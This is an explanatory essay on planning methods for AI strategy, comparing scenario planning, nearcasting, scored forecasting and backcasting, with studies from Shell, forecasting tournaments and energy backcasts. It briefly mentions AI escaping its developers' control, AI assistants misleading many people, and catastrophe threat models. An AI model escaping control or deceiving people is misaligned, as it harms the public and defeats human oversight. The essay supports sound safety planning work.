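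A stated assumption can still turn into an official future if people use it for long enough. In Van der Heijden's account, people in an organisation who see the world similarly make similar plans and so have similar experiences, which makes their views even more alike, until they gradually shut out deviant ideas. Forethought worries that something similar has happened in AI strategy. It thinks the silent intelligence explosion, in which general AI arrives in a world much like ours, gets too much attention because it is easier to visualise than the alternatives. This is Forethought's impression, and it has not surveyed planners to confirm it.

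GBN's method suggests a way to check whether AI safety organisations have an official future. An outsider could ignore the caveats in the organisations' papers and look at what they fund and build. If nearly all of it would be useless in a world where, for example, governments had taken over the leading AI projects, then the organisations have an official future. Karnofsky's intention to relax his assumptions later closely resembles Scearce and Fulton's advice to start from the official future and write stories that depart from it. Those later stories provide the protection, because a planner who never writes them is left with a single future.

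### Sorting out what "as today" means

The assumption that the world will be "as today" combines many separate claims, some much safer than others. A planner can sort them by asking what keeps each one true and how long that will last.

Some claims follow from predetermined elements, like the rain on the upper Ganges in Wack's example. Rodriguez and Cox give another possible example in notes on a podcast about slowing AI down. They say that even if AI stayed at today's capabilities, it would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. The size of that effect is a guess, but the AI systems already exist, and people are still finding uses for them. So one of the safest assumptions a planner can make is that present conditions will change even without further progress in AI.

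Other conditions last for a while because they change slowly. Van der Heijden considers inertia the most important source of predictability apart from the laws of nature, but adds that its effect wears off with time. The pace of legislation is an example that matters for AI. A parliament that needs two years to pass a major law will probably still need about that long three years from now, because its procedures and party divisions change slowly. A planner can rely on this for a few years, but should set a date to check it again, and a crisis could speed up legislation before then.

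People believe the remaining claims out of habit, because they were true the last time anyone looked. In late 2025, one such claim, backed by good evidence, was that AI could help with parts of a job but could hardly ever complete a whole paid project by itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients on online platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest had taken more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. The agents received the same instructions and files the freelancers had used. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

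That score applied only to the agents available in one month. When Mazeika and colleagues compared the agents with one another, they found that all of them were well below the human standard but steadily improving towards higher pass rates. Anyone who kept planning as if AI could not finish such projects, without checking newer results, would have been relying on habit.

The index covers only part of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people and some work that was hard to evaluate, such as back-end software development. They also measured what AI can do, not what employers use it for. Still, a nearcaster who used the October 2025 score would need to recheck it much sooner than an estimate of how long it takes to pass a law. Karnofsky suggested repeating nearcasts, without saying how often. Every few years may be enough for assumptions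 about institutions, but it is too seldom for assumptions about what AI can do, because AI had overtaken the 2022 forecast about Python code by 2023.

### The order in which AI changes things

Forethought's main argument is that AI will transform many things, and that the order of those transformations matters. An early one can change who has power, how people think about AI, and what tools they have for dealing with the next. The order therefore determines how much the world still resembles ours when the most capable systems arrive.

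Forethought describes one path to general AI on which AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. By the time general AI arrives, people who use the right tools understand their situation better than anyone can now, and agreements on a scale that looks hopeless today may be feasible. A planner who expected this would prepare for ambitious cooperation, rely less on the way governments currently reach decisions, and guard against AI assistants that mislead large numbers of people. A planner who assumed today's institutions would miss both the chance for cooperation and the risk of mass deception.

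Forethought concludes that people who focus on general AI and ignore earlier changes are implicitly betting on something close to the silent path. They could argue that AI will advance too fast for its other uses to spread first. Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to ones that could bring important changes, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a new tool quickly once it is good enough.

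Which side is right depends largely on whether people put capable AI to use before developers build general AI. Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not settle that question, because AI may be able to do a job long before employers use it to do that job.

Forethought adds that the order in which AI capabilities arrive is not fixed. For instance, funders and developers could speed up coordination tools so that these arrive before the most dangerous systems. A nearcaster who takes today's world as given can easily overlook the option of changing it first.

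Karnofsky's defence of nearcasting is still the best one. He argues that the assumption of a familiar world holds best if transformative AI arrives early, which is also when preparation is most valuable. Forethought agrees that safety work could have an outsized influence on the silent path, where few other people would be paying attention, and does not think focusing on that path is clearly wrong. But it also sees extra leverage on some of the other paths, and doubts that the people now working on AI safety are often well placed to help on the silent one.

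The defence also assumes that if transformative AI arrives early, the world will be unchanged when it does. That is reasonable for laws and institutions, which change little in two years, but much less so for anything that depends on what AI can do, which can change a great deal in that time. A planner who expects transformative AI in 2028 should therefore assume that parliaments will be as they are today, but not that AI agents will be, or that people will still do nearly all freelance work.

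Forethought's case for working on early transformations is partly a case for short-range planning. People can predict the next change better than later ones, and only people alive before it happens can prepare for it. Later changes will have later planners, probably with AI to help them. This suggests a modest change to nearcasting. Planners could first apply the method to the next large change that AI is likely to bring, since that change will start from conditions close to today's. They could then begin the following nearcast from the world that change produces.

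## Is planning useful for its predictions or for what planners learn?

Shell's planners expected the oil crisis about two years later than it came and underestimated how far the price would rise. If their scenarios helped the company anyway, they did so by some means other than exact prediction. Arie de Geus, who later ran planning at Shell, argued in "Planning as Learning", a 1988 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, that the purpose of planning was to change managers' minds and that the plans themselves mattered much less. The work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent much of his career scoring experts' predictions, supports the opposite worry, that people who never check their predictions can't correct them or tell whether they have learned anything.

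The two views lead to different advice for a nearcaster. De Geus's view implies that the Magma story could be worth writing even if most of its details are wrong, while Tetlock's implies that someone should check the details and count the errors.

### "What would we do, if it happened?"

The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* describes an exercise that Shell's planners ran for the company's top managers in 1985. Oil cost $28 a barrel, and the price was rising. The planners asked the managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16, which de Geus recalled as "the end of the world to oil people". Without debating whether the price would really fall, the managers had to say what their government and competitors would do and what, if anything, they would do themselves.

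In his *Stockton Lecture* (1990), de Geus explained why the planners left that question out. Oil company boards worried about a price fall throughout 1985, but they could spend hours discussing whether it would happen and reach no conclusion. The energy consultant Dan Yergin told de Geus he knew of no company that had asked what it would do if the price fell. Shell evidently had, so Yergin either meant other companies or had not heard about it.

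After the exercise, Shell assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 oil had dropped to $10 a barrel, and Shell announced two new fields in the North Sea while other companies were announcing mass layoffs. The planners had overestimated the price by $6, but a cheaper platform was useful at either price. This is good evidence for de Geus's view, though it comes from Shell and does not include what rivals were spending on platforms.

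The exercise still relied on a rough prediction. If the planners had asked about oil at $50, the managers might have learned just as much about making decisions, but they would have prepared for the wrong event. The planners chose a fall in the price, which the press was already discussing.

De Geus based his theory on the work of David Ingvar, a Swedish neurobiologist. Ingvar suggested that the brain constantly makes plans for possible futures, stores them, and uses them to decide which incoming information matters. De Geus gives the example of a Frenchman who has driven to London and plans to catch the ferry home that evening. He would notice a short radio item about a walk-out at Dover that most listeners ignore. By analogy, a company with only one plan will miss most warnings. Ingvar's idea was a hypothesis about brains, and companies may not work the same way, but it fits what Wilkinson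 and Kupers heard about how readily Shell's directors recognised the crisis in 1973.

De Geus also thought that making a decision was a kind of learning. Managers have to notice a change, work out what it means for the company, reach a conclusion and act on it. He reported that this took 18 months for a major internal change, and sometimes five years or more. He also reported that managers went through these steps three times as fast if they had experimented beforehand on a computer model of their business, much as pilots train in a flight simulator. He did not explain how he measured this.

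Some of the best evidence against lasting learning also comes from de Geus. *Strategy Reviews as Learning* describes a team of internal consultants who worked with some 40 of Shell's operating companies and business units over four years. They interviewed managers privately, brought out unquestioned assumptions, and helped each management team build a shared picture of its problem. The teams valued this work, and it often succeeded. But when Shell checked two to three years later, there was "not a trace left" of the more systematic methods the consultants had introduced.

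Checks like these are important because planners can easily defend any plan that turned out wrong by saying they learned a lot. Unless someone later checks whether they did, no result could count against that claim.

### Eisenhower's maps

People who value planning for its lessons often quote Dwight Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He said this as president, in a November 1957 speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference. The blog post *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the passage, which is about maps.

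Before the First World War, the American army's staff college at Leavenworth taught officers with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Some reformers thought this was silly and replaced the maps with ones of places where the army "just might fight a battle", including Leavenworth itself and Gettysburg. About two years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is unexpected by definition, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. He said the first step is to discard the old plans and start again, but people who have not been planning can't start intelligently.

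When Eisenhower said that plans are worthless but planning is everything, he was talking only about plans made long in advance for emergencies. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) traces the idea to a 1950 letter in which he credited an unnamed soldier with the view that "peace-time plans" have no particular value but peace-time planning is indispensable.

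The story of the maps also gives some support to the view that predictions matter. The reformers wrongly predicted where the army would fight. Officers who had trained on the old maps would have arrived in France already knowing some of the ground, so the choice of maps mattered.

### The case for keeping score

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which more than 25,000 people made over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit its success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining their estimates. They could test these methods because the forecasters gave probabilities for events that either happened or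 did not.

Most predictions in business are harder to check. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) point out in *Superforecasting* that people often keep them vague on purpose, to leave room for excuses. If a manager is "fairly sure" that a new employee will meet her sales targets, nobody can score the prediction unless the manager adds a probability and a deadline, such as an 80 per cent chance that she will meet them within a year.

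A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The manager scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the employee succeeds and 0.8², or 0.64, if she fails. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. One score means little because a good forecaster can be unlucky, but an average over many predictions shows whether events the forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time.

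Paul Schoemaker is best known for his work on scenario planning, so the article brings the two traditions together. He and Tetlock recommend that a team explore a question from several angles, argue about what it has found, and then settle on a probability that can be scored. They also want companies to record a team's assumptions and data at the time. Such a record from Shell would have helped historians, who have had to rely heavily on what Wack and his colleagues remembered.

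Schoemaker and Tetlock do not think this works for every question. They advise companies to concentrate on questions where some evidence exists but judgement still matters, and not to waste effort on those that are too hard, such as when the next game-changing technology will come out of a Silicon Valley garage. The arrival date of transformative AI looks like another question that is too hard. A nearcaster would probably learn more from smaller questions that will have answers within a year or two.

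### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, but experiments have produced mixed results. In 1993 Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margin and market share after working with scenarios. In another of his experiments, University of Chicago students estimated how many gold medals the United States would win at the next summer Olympics, relative to another leading country, and gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer. Students who first listed reasons why the result might be higher or lower than in the past gave significantly wider ranges than the control group, often by more than half.

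Wider ranges are probably an improvement, since people who take such quizzes commonly miss the right answer with at least half of their "90 per cent" ranges. But width alone does not show that the students had become more accurate.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found instead that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. They gave 186 students no scenario, one scenario or two, then asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

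The two findings may be compatible. Schoemaker measured the width of the ranges people gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek also asked people how confident they were in their forecasts. Someone who has just read about the causes of murder may see more possible outcomes and still feel better qualified to predict the murder rate. A reader of a detailed AI scenario could likewise become more confident in their own timeline without any new evidence for it.

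Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias against another. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a plainer claim that the story includes, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. A story with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has only about a 33 per cent chance of coming true as told (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). The detail still makes it feel plausible, which can persuade managers to take an unfamiliar future seriously. If planners write only one vivid story about AI, that future gets all of this advantage instead of sharing it with contrasting ones.

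Imagining several futures can also distort forecasts. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Mind Wide Open*, summarises an exercise in which Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including ways it might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total was 158 per cent. Each outcome seemed more likely once the experts had pictured it, and they raised their estimates for events that never happened. Specialists who were open to many different ideas, usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, while experts who dismissed the strange scenarios did better.

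A planner can correct the total by dividing every estimate by 1.58, so that 40 per cent becomes about 25 per cent. The estimates will still be distorted if more vivid stories raised some of them more than others. Someone who reads only one AI scenario is worse off, because they have no total to check.

Asking people to consider every outcome does not reliably reduce overconfidence either. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2019) had participants predict sports results or other people's preferences. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants usually became more overconfident when they also had to say how likely each possible outcome was. Hu and Simmons think the task reinforced what people already believed.

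In the Good Judgment Project, scenario training improved forecasters' accuracy by around 10 per cent, about as much as training in probability, according to Collins's *Better forecasting*. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) puts the benefit at 6 to 11 per cent, from training that took less than an hour. The scenario course taught forecasters to explore assumptions, imagine best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. That last check may explain why they did better than Tetlock's experts on Canada, though the two tests differed in many other ways.

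### What scenarios do to decisions

Most of these experiments used students or asked participants about decisions they did not have to make. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people closer to real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments in ports, roads and railways for the next 30 years. The experts included government planners and freight company executives.

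A few days before each workshop, the experts judged every proposed investment and said how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed it, and used poker chips to vote on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. Everyone then saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. Finally, the experts answered the original questions again.

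In the first workshop, 55.1 per cent of 343 judgements changed. In the second, 69.5 per cent of 285 changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. Some experts became more confident and others less. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence, but they seemed to make people reconsider their judgements.

The workshops had no control group, however, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. People often answer the same question slightly differently a few days later, and the researchers counted any change in confidence as a changed judgement. The first workshop used a four-point confidence scale and the second a seven-point one, which may partly explain why more judgements changed in the second. In the first workshop, the share of judgements in favour of an investment fell only from 80 to 73 per cent.

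In the second workshop, experts who changed their minds about an investment tended to move towards their group's vote on it. When the group had voted an investment useful, 62.9 per cent of the changes were in its favour, and when the group had voted it wasteful, 68.6 per cent were against. This is partly circular, since the same experts had cast the votes, but it suggests that people who spend a morning in one imagined future start to favour what would work there. Experts who had been most certain beforehand changed their judgements less often, so a vivid AI scenario may have most influence on readers who had no firm view.

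In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before seeing the scenarios, they chose to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option, 65.2 per cent of the time. Afterwards they chose that option about half the time, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12.3 to 23.1 per cent.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a comparison group that supports the same conclusion. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

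So scenarios may improve decisions even when they do not improve forecasts. This supports scenario planning more than nearcasting, because the benefit in both studies came after people had considered several futures.

### Two minutes of training

AI plans may also depend on the judgement of government officials, who have strong reasons to assess risks accurately. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of how likely various statements were to be true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

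When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that benefit.

Friedman then gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). That is a useful gain for so little effort, and almost all of it came from greater caution. But even these officials would have scored better by always answering 50 per cent. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasted.

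Another of his tests is especially relevant to single-story scenarios. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent. Officials tended to believe whichever version they were shown. Similarly, if some people are asked how likely AI is to escape its developers' control and others how likely it is to stay under control, their average answers may add up to more than 100 per cent. Surveys of an AI scenario's readers should therefore ask the question both ways.

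These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they have time. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. That is a reason to measure a group's judgement before trying to correct it.

### Can repeated nearcasts teach anything?

Karnofsky hoped that people would learn by repeating nearcasts every few years and comparing the results. De Geus's experience at Shell is discouraging, because improved methods disappeared there within two to three years. Karnofsky might leave about that long between nearcasts, so a new group of planners could easily start again from nothing.

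Comparing conclusions also doesn't show why they changed. If the advice in a 2029 nearcast differs from the advice in a 2026 one, the world may have changed, or the planners may have different opinions. To tell these apart, planners would have to record their reasons and say in advance which developments would change their advice.

Planners could also add forecasts to the story. The delay that Karnofsky allows Magma is a premise, so nobody can score it for accuracy. But a planner could estimate the chance that, by the end of next year, a rival will match the leading company's best released model within six months of its release. If planners give such events a 20 per cent chance and they happen half the time, the assumed lead is probably too long. Planners would learn this before anyone builds transformative AI, so scoring forecasts would give them better feedback than comparing one nearcast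 with another.

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, and recommends scenario planning as a complement. That is a good reason to test plans against several futures, but the predictions that can be scored are still worth scoring. Bad scores on short-term questions would be a useful warning, though good scores would not prove that a nearcast's advice is right, since the advice concerns a situation that nobody has yet faced.

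### AI tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or other groups and respond to an unfolding crisis. The AI Futures Project ran such exercises while it was writing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. These exercises can reveal moves that an author working alone would not have thought of, which is useful even if the players learn nothing.

In the 2024 exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith described for RAND, participants' advice depended on an assumption about lead time, which gave planners a reason to research that assumption further. But this finding is about what participants recommended during a game, and does not show that they thought or acted differently afterwards.

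Organisers could test for learning by adapting Phadnis and colleagues' method. They could ask participants, before and after the exercise, which policies they favour and how likely they think various outcomes are. A comparison group could spend the same time reading about the subject. Organisers could also randomly assign teams a lead of either three or eighteen months, to measure how much the size of the lead changes their advice.

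Players may leave too confident in the future they have just acted out. If a team that played through a war over AI then rates such a war much more likely than a team whose game ended in a treaty does, the difference comes from the game, not from evidence about the world. The organisers should tell both teams this. They should also question everyone again two or three years later. Shell looked for the effects of its consultants' work after that long and found none.

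## How does backcasting plan from a desired future?

Backcasters start from a future they want, and they care less about how likely it is than about whether people could bring it about. Shell's managers, by contrast, rehearsed their response to a fall in the oil price, which nobody at Shell wanted.

Backcasting came out of a dispute over energy forecasts in the 1970s. Researchers now use it mainly for sustainability problems such as transport, water and climate change, though they do not all define it the same way.

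### Two energy paths

In *Energy Strategy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1976), the physicist Amory Lovins compared two paths for American energy policy over the next fifty years. The "hard" path continued recent trends: demand for energy would keep rising, and the country would meet it largely with big coal and nuclear power stations. On the "soft" path, Americans would use energy much more efficiently and move to renewable sources, burning fossil fuels sparingly in the meantime.

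Lovins complained that planners on the hard path looked ahead "one power station at a time", without an end goal. His soft path "works backward from a strategic goal", and that goal affected what to build first. For instance, a town could pipe hot water to its houses from neighbourhood tanks. It might heat the tanks with coal at first, then switch to solar collectors or wind-driven heat pumps without replacing the whole system. A planner who only compared this year's fuel prices would have no reason to prefer the tanks.

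Lovins also argued that the two paths excluded each other, because money and infrastructure committed to the hard path would make the soft one increasingly difficult to reach. This is still one of the best arguments for backcasting, because a series of decisions that each look sensible can close off a future the planners would have preferred, and they may not notice until it is too late. However, the argument does not show which future is better. A supporter of nuclear power could accept it and conclude that the country should build reactors quickly.

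### Robinson's six steps

Lovins called his technique "backwards-looking analysis". In 1982 John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named it "energy backcasting" and turned it into a procedure. By the time of *Futures under glass* (1990), he was proposing it for environment and development problems in general, over periods of 20 to 100 years. The 1990 version has six steps:

1. Determine the objectives of the study.
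2. Specify the goals, constraints and targets for the future.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning outside conditions that the plan does not control, such as population growth.
5. Construct one or more scenarios that lead from the present to the goals.
6. Analyse the social, economic and environmental impact of each scenario. If it misses the goals or does too much harm, revise it.

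Robinson intended the result to help people compare how feasible different futures were and what they would have to give up for each, rather than to serve as a blueprint.

In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) applied a similar procedure to the Danish region of Zealand. Their goal was for the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. It had used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008, and they projected that it would need 187 by 2050 without intervention. The renewable sources they could measure would supply only 129, but they calculated that savings and greater efficiency could cut demand to 75. By starting from the goal, they found that the region would have to save energy to reach it.

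The figure of 187 petajoules is an ordinary forecast. Damsø and colleagues also studied the present system before working out the details of 2050, because it is hard to specify future demand without knowing what people use energy for now. Backcasters therefore need to understand the present as well as forecasters do, but they don't assume that its trends will continue.

### When the method fits

In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote that backcasting suits complex, persistent problems that need major change. Dominant trends should be part of the problem, and externalities (costs that people impose on others without paying for them) should play a role. The planning period should also be long enough to develop radical alternatives.

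Traffic in a growing city meets all these conditions. Drivers do not pay for the delays and pollution they cause, and a planner who extends the trend will recommend more roads, which may attract more cars. Over 40 years, the city could instead move homes and jobs closer together. Dreborg thought that forecasts based on dominant trends were unlikely to produce such solutions and that people's sense of what is reasonable could prevent change, and an official future can have the same effect.

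Many problems don't need backcasting. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) compares three current versions of the method. In Höjer's version, planners set a goal and then ask whether they could reach it without structural change. If they could, ordinary planning is enough.

### Who chooses the future?

Robinson's steps do not specify who sets the goals. In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began inviting companies, government bodies, scientists and public interest groups to help design the future that these groups were supposed to bring about. The researchers hoped that people who helped write a plan would be more willing to carry it out.

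Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt later described this participatory version in five stages. First, the participants agree on the problem and on how to run the project. Second, they develop a vision of the future. Third, they work back from it, which Kishita and colleagues describe as asking what has to change, how, and who would have to do it. Fourth, they work out the pathway in detail and draw up an agenda of follow-up work. Finally, they try to get organisations to adopt the results, which Robinson's procedure had left to others.

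Even when many people take part in backcasting, a few can still make the most important choices. In the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, planners assumed that the world's population would double and that wealth per person would grow fivefold. They wanted to halve the total environmental burden, so the burden per unit of wealth had to fall by a factor of 2 × 5 × 2, or 20. Senior people in the ministries and some leading companies approved this "factor 20" before the individual studies began. The other participants could discuss how to reach the target, but they had not chosen it.

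### Backcasting from principles

The Zealand study worked back from an end state that specified how much wind power, biogas and heat for houses there would be. The Natural Step, an organisation that advises companies and communities on sustainability, instead works back from principles that any acceptable future must meet, such as falling emissions, protected ecosystems and fair use of resources. This is similar to how a chess player aims for checkmate without deciding in advance where every piece will stand. A company checks its present activities against the principles, imagines ways of operating that would satisfy them, and chooses steps in that direction.

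*Backcasting* (Holmberg and Robert, 2000) recommends the method for complex problems, where a detailed picture of the future is likely to be wrong somewhere. People may also agree more easily on principles than on a detailed picture. For example, two companies can agree that emissions must fall but disagree about nuclear power.

Principles give planners less guidance than a description of the end state. A town cannot work out from "reduce emissions" which pipes to lay or when to start, so planners who want dated milestones have to describe at least part of the end state.

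### A worked example

Suppose a town emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2030 and wants to emit no more than 20,000 in 2050. It has to cut its annual emissions by 80,000 tonnes over 20 years, or by 4,000 tonnes each year if it proceeds evenly. Its milestones are then 80,000 tonnes for 2035, 60,000 for 2040 and 40,000 for 2045.

In 2035 the town is still emitting 92,000 tonnes a year. If it keeps the 2050 target, it must cut annual emissions by 72,000 tonnes in 15 years, or 4,800 tonnes each year, and the milestones for 2040 and 2045 rise to 68,000 and 44,000. However, the climate responds to the total carbon dioxide emitted over the years, and the late start adds 120,000 tonnes to that total. To keep the original total, the town would have to cut annual emissions by nearly 5,900 tonnes each year and reach 4,000 tonnes by 2050.

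| Emissions in thousands of tonnes | Original plan | After the miss, same 2050 target | After the miss, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2035 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| 2040 | 60 | 68 | 63 |
| 2045 | 40 | 44 | 33 |
| 2050 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total, 2030 to 2050 | 1,200 | 1,320 | 1,200 |

After the miss, the town has to decide what its goal was. A council that wrote down only "20,000 tonnes by 2050" may not notice that it has given up part of the benefit.

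Backcasting is more informative when the steps depend on one another than when it only divides a target evenly. Suppose the town wants no gas boilers running in 2050 and a boiler lasts 15 years. Then nobody should install one after 2035. If installers need three years' notice of a ban, the council must pass it by 2032, and if a ban takes two years to draft and debate, work on it must start in 2030. If work starts in 2032 instead, some boilers will run until 2052, unless the town pays their owners to scrap them early.

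### Objections to planning backwards

The desired future may be unreachable, though backcasters can reply that finding this out is one purpose of the exercise. For example, the Zealand calculation could have shown that the region lacked the resources to supply itself. This reply is weaker when the limits are political. The region had no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan, and an energy calculation can't show whether they would have done so.

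People may disagree about which future is desirable. Involving more people helps, though those who expect to lose from the plan may stay away. Planners can also prepare several visions and compare their costs. People agree more easily about a distant future because they don't have to give anything up for it yet, so their agreement may not mean they support the first step.

An endpoint that everyone wants may still turn out to be a mistake. Planners can guard against this by revising the goal as they learn, or by favouring early steps useful for several goals. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, tried the second approach in a project on Europe's fresh water. Participants first wrote four scenarios of how Europe might develop. They then had to treat each scenario as beyond their influence and work back from a desirable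 future for water within it. Kok and colleagues found 15 elements that could be effective in all four scenarios.

This combines backcasting with Shell's method and addresses the worry that a plan will only work if the rest of the world cooperates. But the evidence that the 15 elements were robust was the judgement of workshop participants, who were also somewhat more critical of the backcasting and its results than of the scenarios.

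Dave Snowden, a management consultant known for the Cynefin framework, raises a more basic objection. His framework separates problems that experts can solve by analysis from complex ones, in which cause and effect become clear only in hindsight. If people keep reacting to one another in unexpected ways, nobody can trace a reliable chain of causes back from a future state to the present. Snowden therefore prefers to start from the present, try small experiments that can fail safely, and expand the ones that work.

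He is milder about backcasting itself in The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012). He places it in a tradition of defining an ideal end state and closing the gap between it and the present, and points out that it assumes causality, just as forecasting does. He grants that scientists and engineers can objectively judge whether the steps in an energy plan are feasible, even when political support is very uncertain. He also sees why the method suits complex long-term issues, since people reach consensus more easily when they look beyond the short term.

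The Natural Step, by contrast, sees complexity as a reason why planners should work back from principles. It argues that models of social systems can make predictions only with absurdly simple assumptions. Planners who start from principles don't have to predict a detailed end state, but they still have to guess what their first steps will lead to.

Snowden's objection is stronger against claims that a series of steps will be *enough* to reach the goal than against claims that a step is *necessary*. Banning new boilers in 2035 may not rid the town of boilers by 2050, because residents may break the law or vote out the council. But if people go on installing boilers until 2045 and keep them for 15 years, there will still be boilers in 2050. A backcast is therefore most reliable as a list of what must happen and the latest date at which each thing can happen.

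### Theories of victory

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a backcast is a "theory of victory". Convergence Analysis defines this as a description of how the world avoids an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human power or freedom) and of the events that lead directly to that result. A threat model describes how such a catastrophe happens. Convergence Analysis suggests that theories of victory may be more useful than threat models for judging strategies, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. Planners still need threat models, because a strategy for one kind of victory can fail due to a danger they overlooked.

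Convergence Analysis proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Some theories don't guide action, such as "making AI safe turns out to be easy", which describes a good future that nobody can bring about by planning. People can, however, work towards strong international regulation.

Sustainability matters because a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total never rises above about 18 per cent. A theory of victory that ends with the first safe system leaves out most of the problem, because it doesn't explain what makes the risk keep falling afterwards.

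The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes close to a full backcast. Its goal is to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for ten years, starting in 2030. A planner can start from that goal and ask what it requires. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to hold back for that long unless it can verify that the other is doing the same. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiating the terms takes one year and setting up verification then takes two. Talks would have to start by January 2027 for the delay to begin in January 2030. Any realistic durations would also put the first step well before 2030.

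A nearcaster can easily miss what has to be done earlier to reach a good outcome. Karnofsky's story about the company Magma opens about a year before Magma could build transformative AI, when it would be too late to start building a system of inspections. The story also takes as given how long Magma could delay. A backcaster would ask how much delay a good outcome needs, and what governments and companies could do beforehand to make that delay possible.

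Nearcasting is better than backcasting at showing what to do when the desired future does not arrive. If the two governments never begin talks, *AI 2040* offers little help to a company that is a few months ahead of its rivals. The related alignment roadmap includes Plan C, which is meant for a company in roughly that position. The town in the worked example could respond to a missed milestone by cutting faster later. But if someone builds superintelligence in 2030, there may be no later milestones to tighten, so a backcast for AI needs a separate plan in case a step fails.

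AI also only partly meets Dreborg's conditions. Competition between developers is a trend that is part of the problem, and the developers impose risks on people who have no say. But Robinson designed backcasting for periods of at least 20 years. If transformative AI is two years away, most laws, institutions and rivalries will still be in place when it arrives, and planners will have few alternative futures to choose from. Backcasting is more useful if transformative AI is ten or twenty years away, when nearcasting's assumption of a familiar world is also less likely to hold.

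A planner who doesn't know which case applies can begin with steps that both methods recommend, such as keeping AI models from being stolen. Hobbhahn's plan for a single company requires this. Governments trying to delay superintelligence would need it too, because their agreement would be worth little if a third party could steal the most advanced models and continue developing them.

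## What became of energy and sustainability backcasts?

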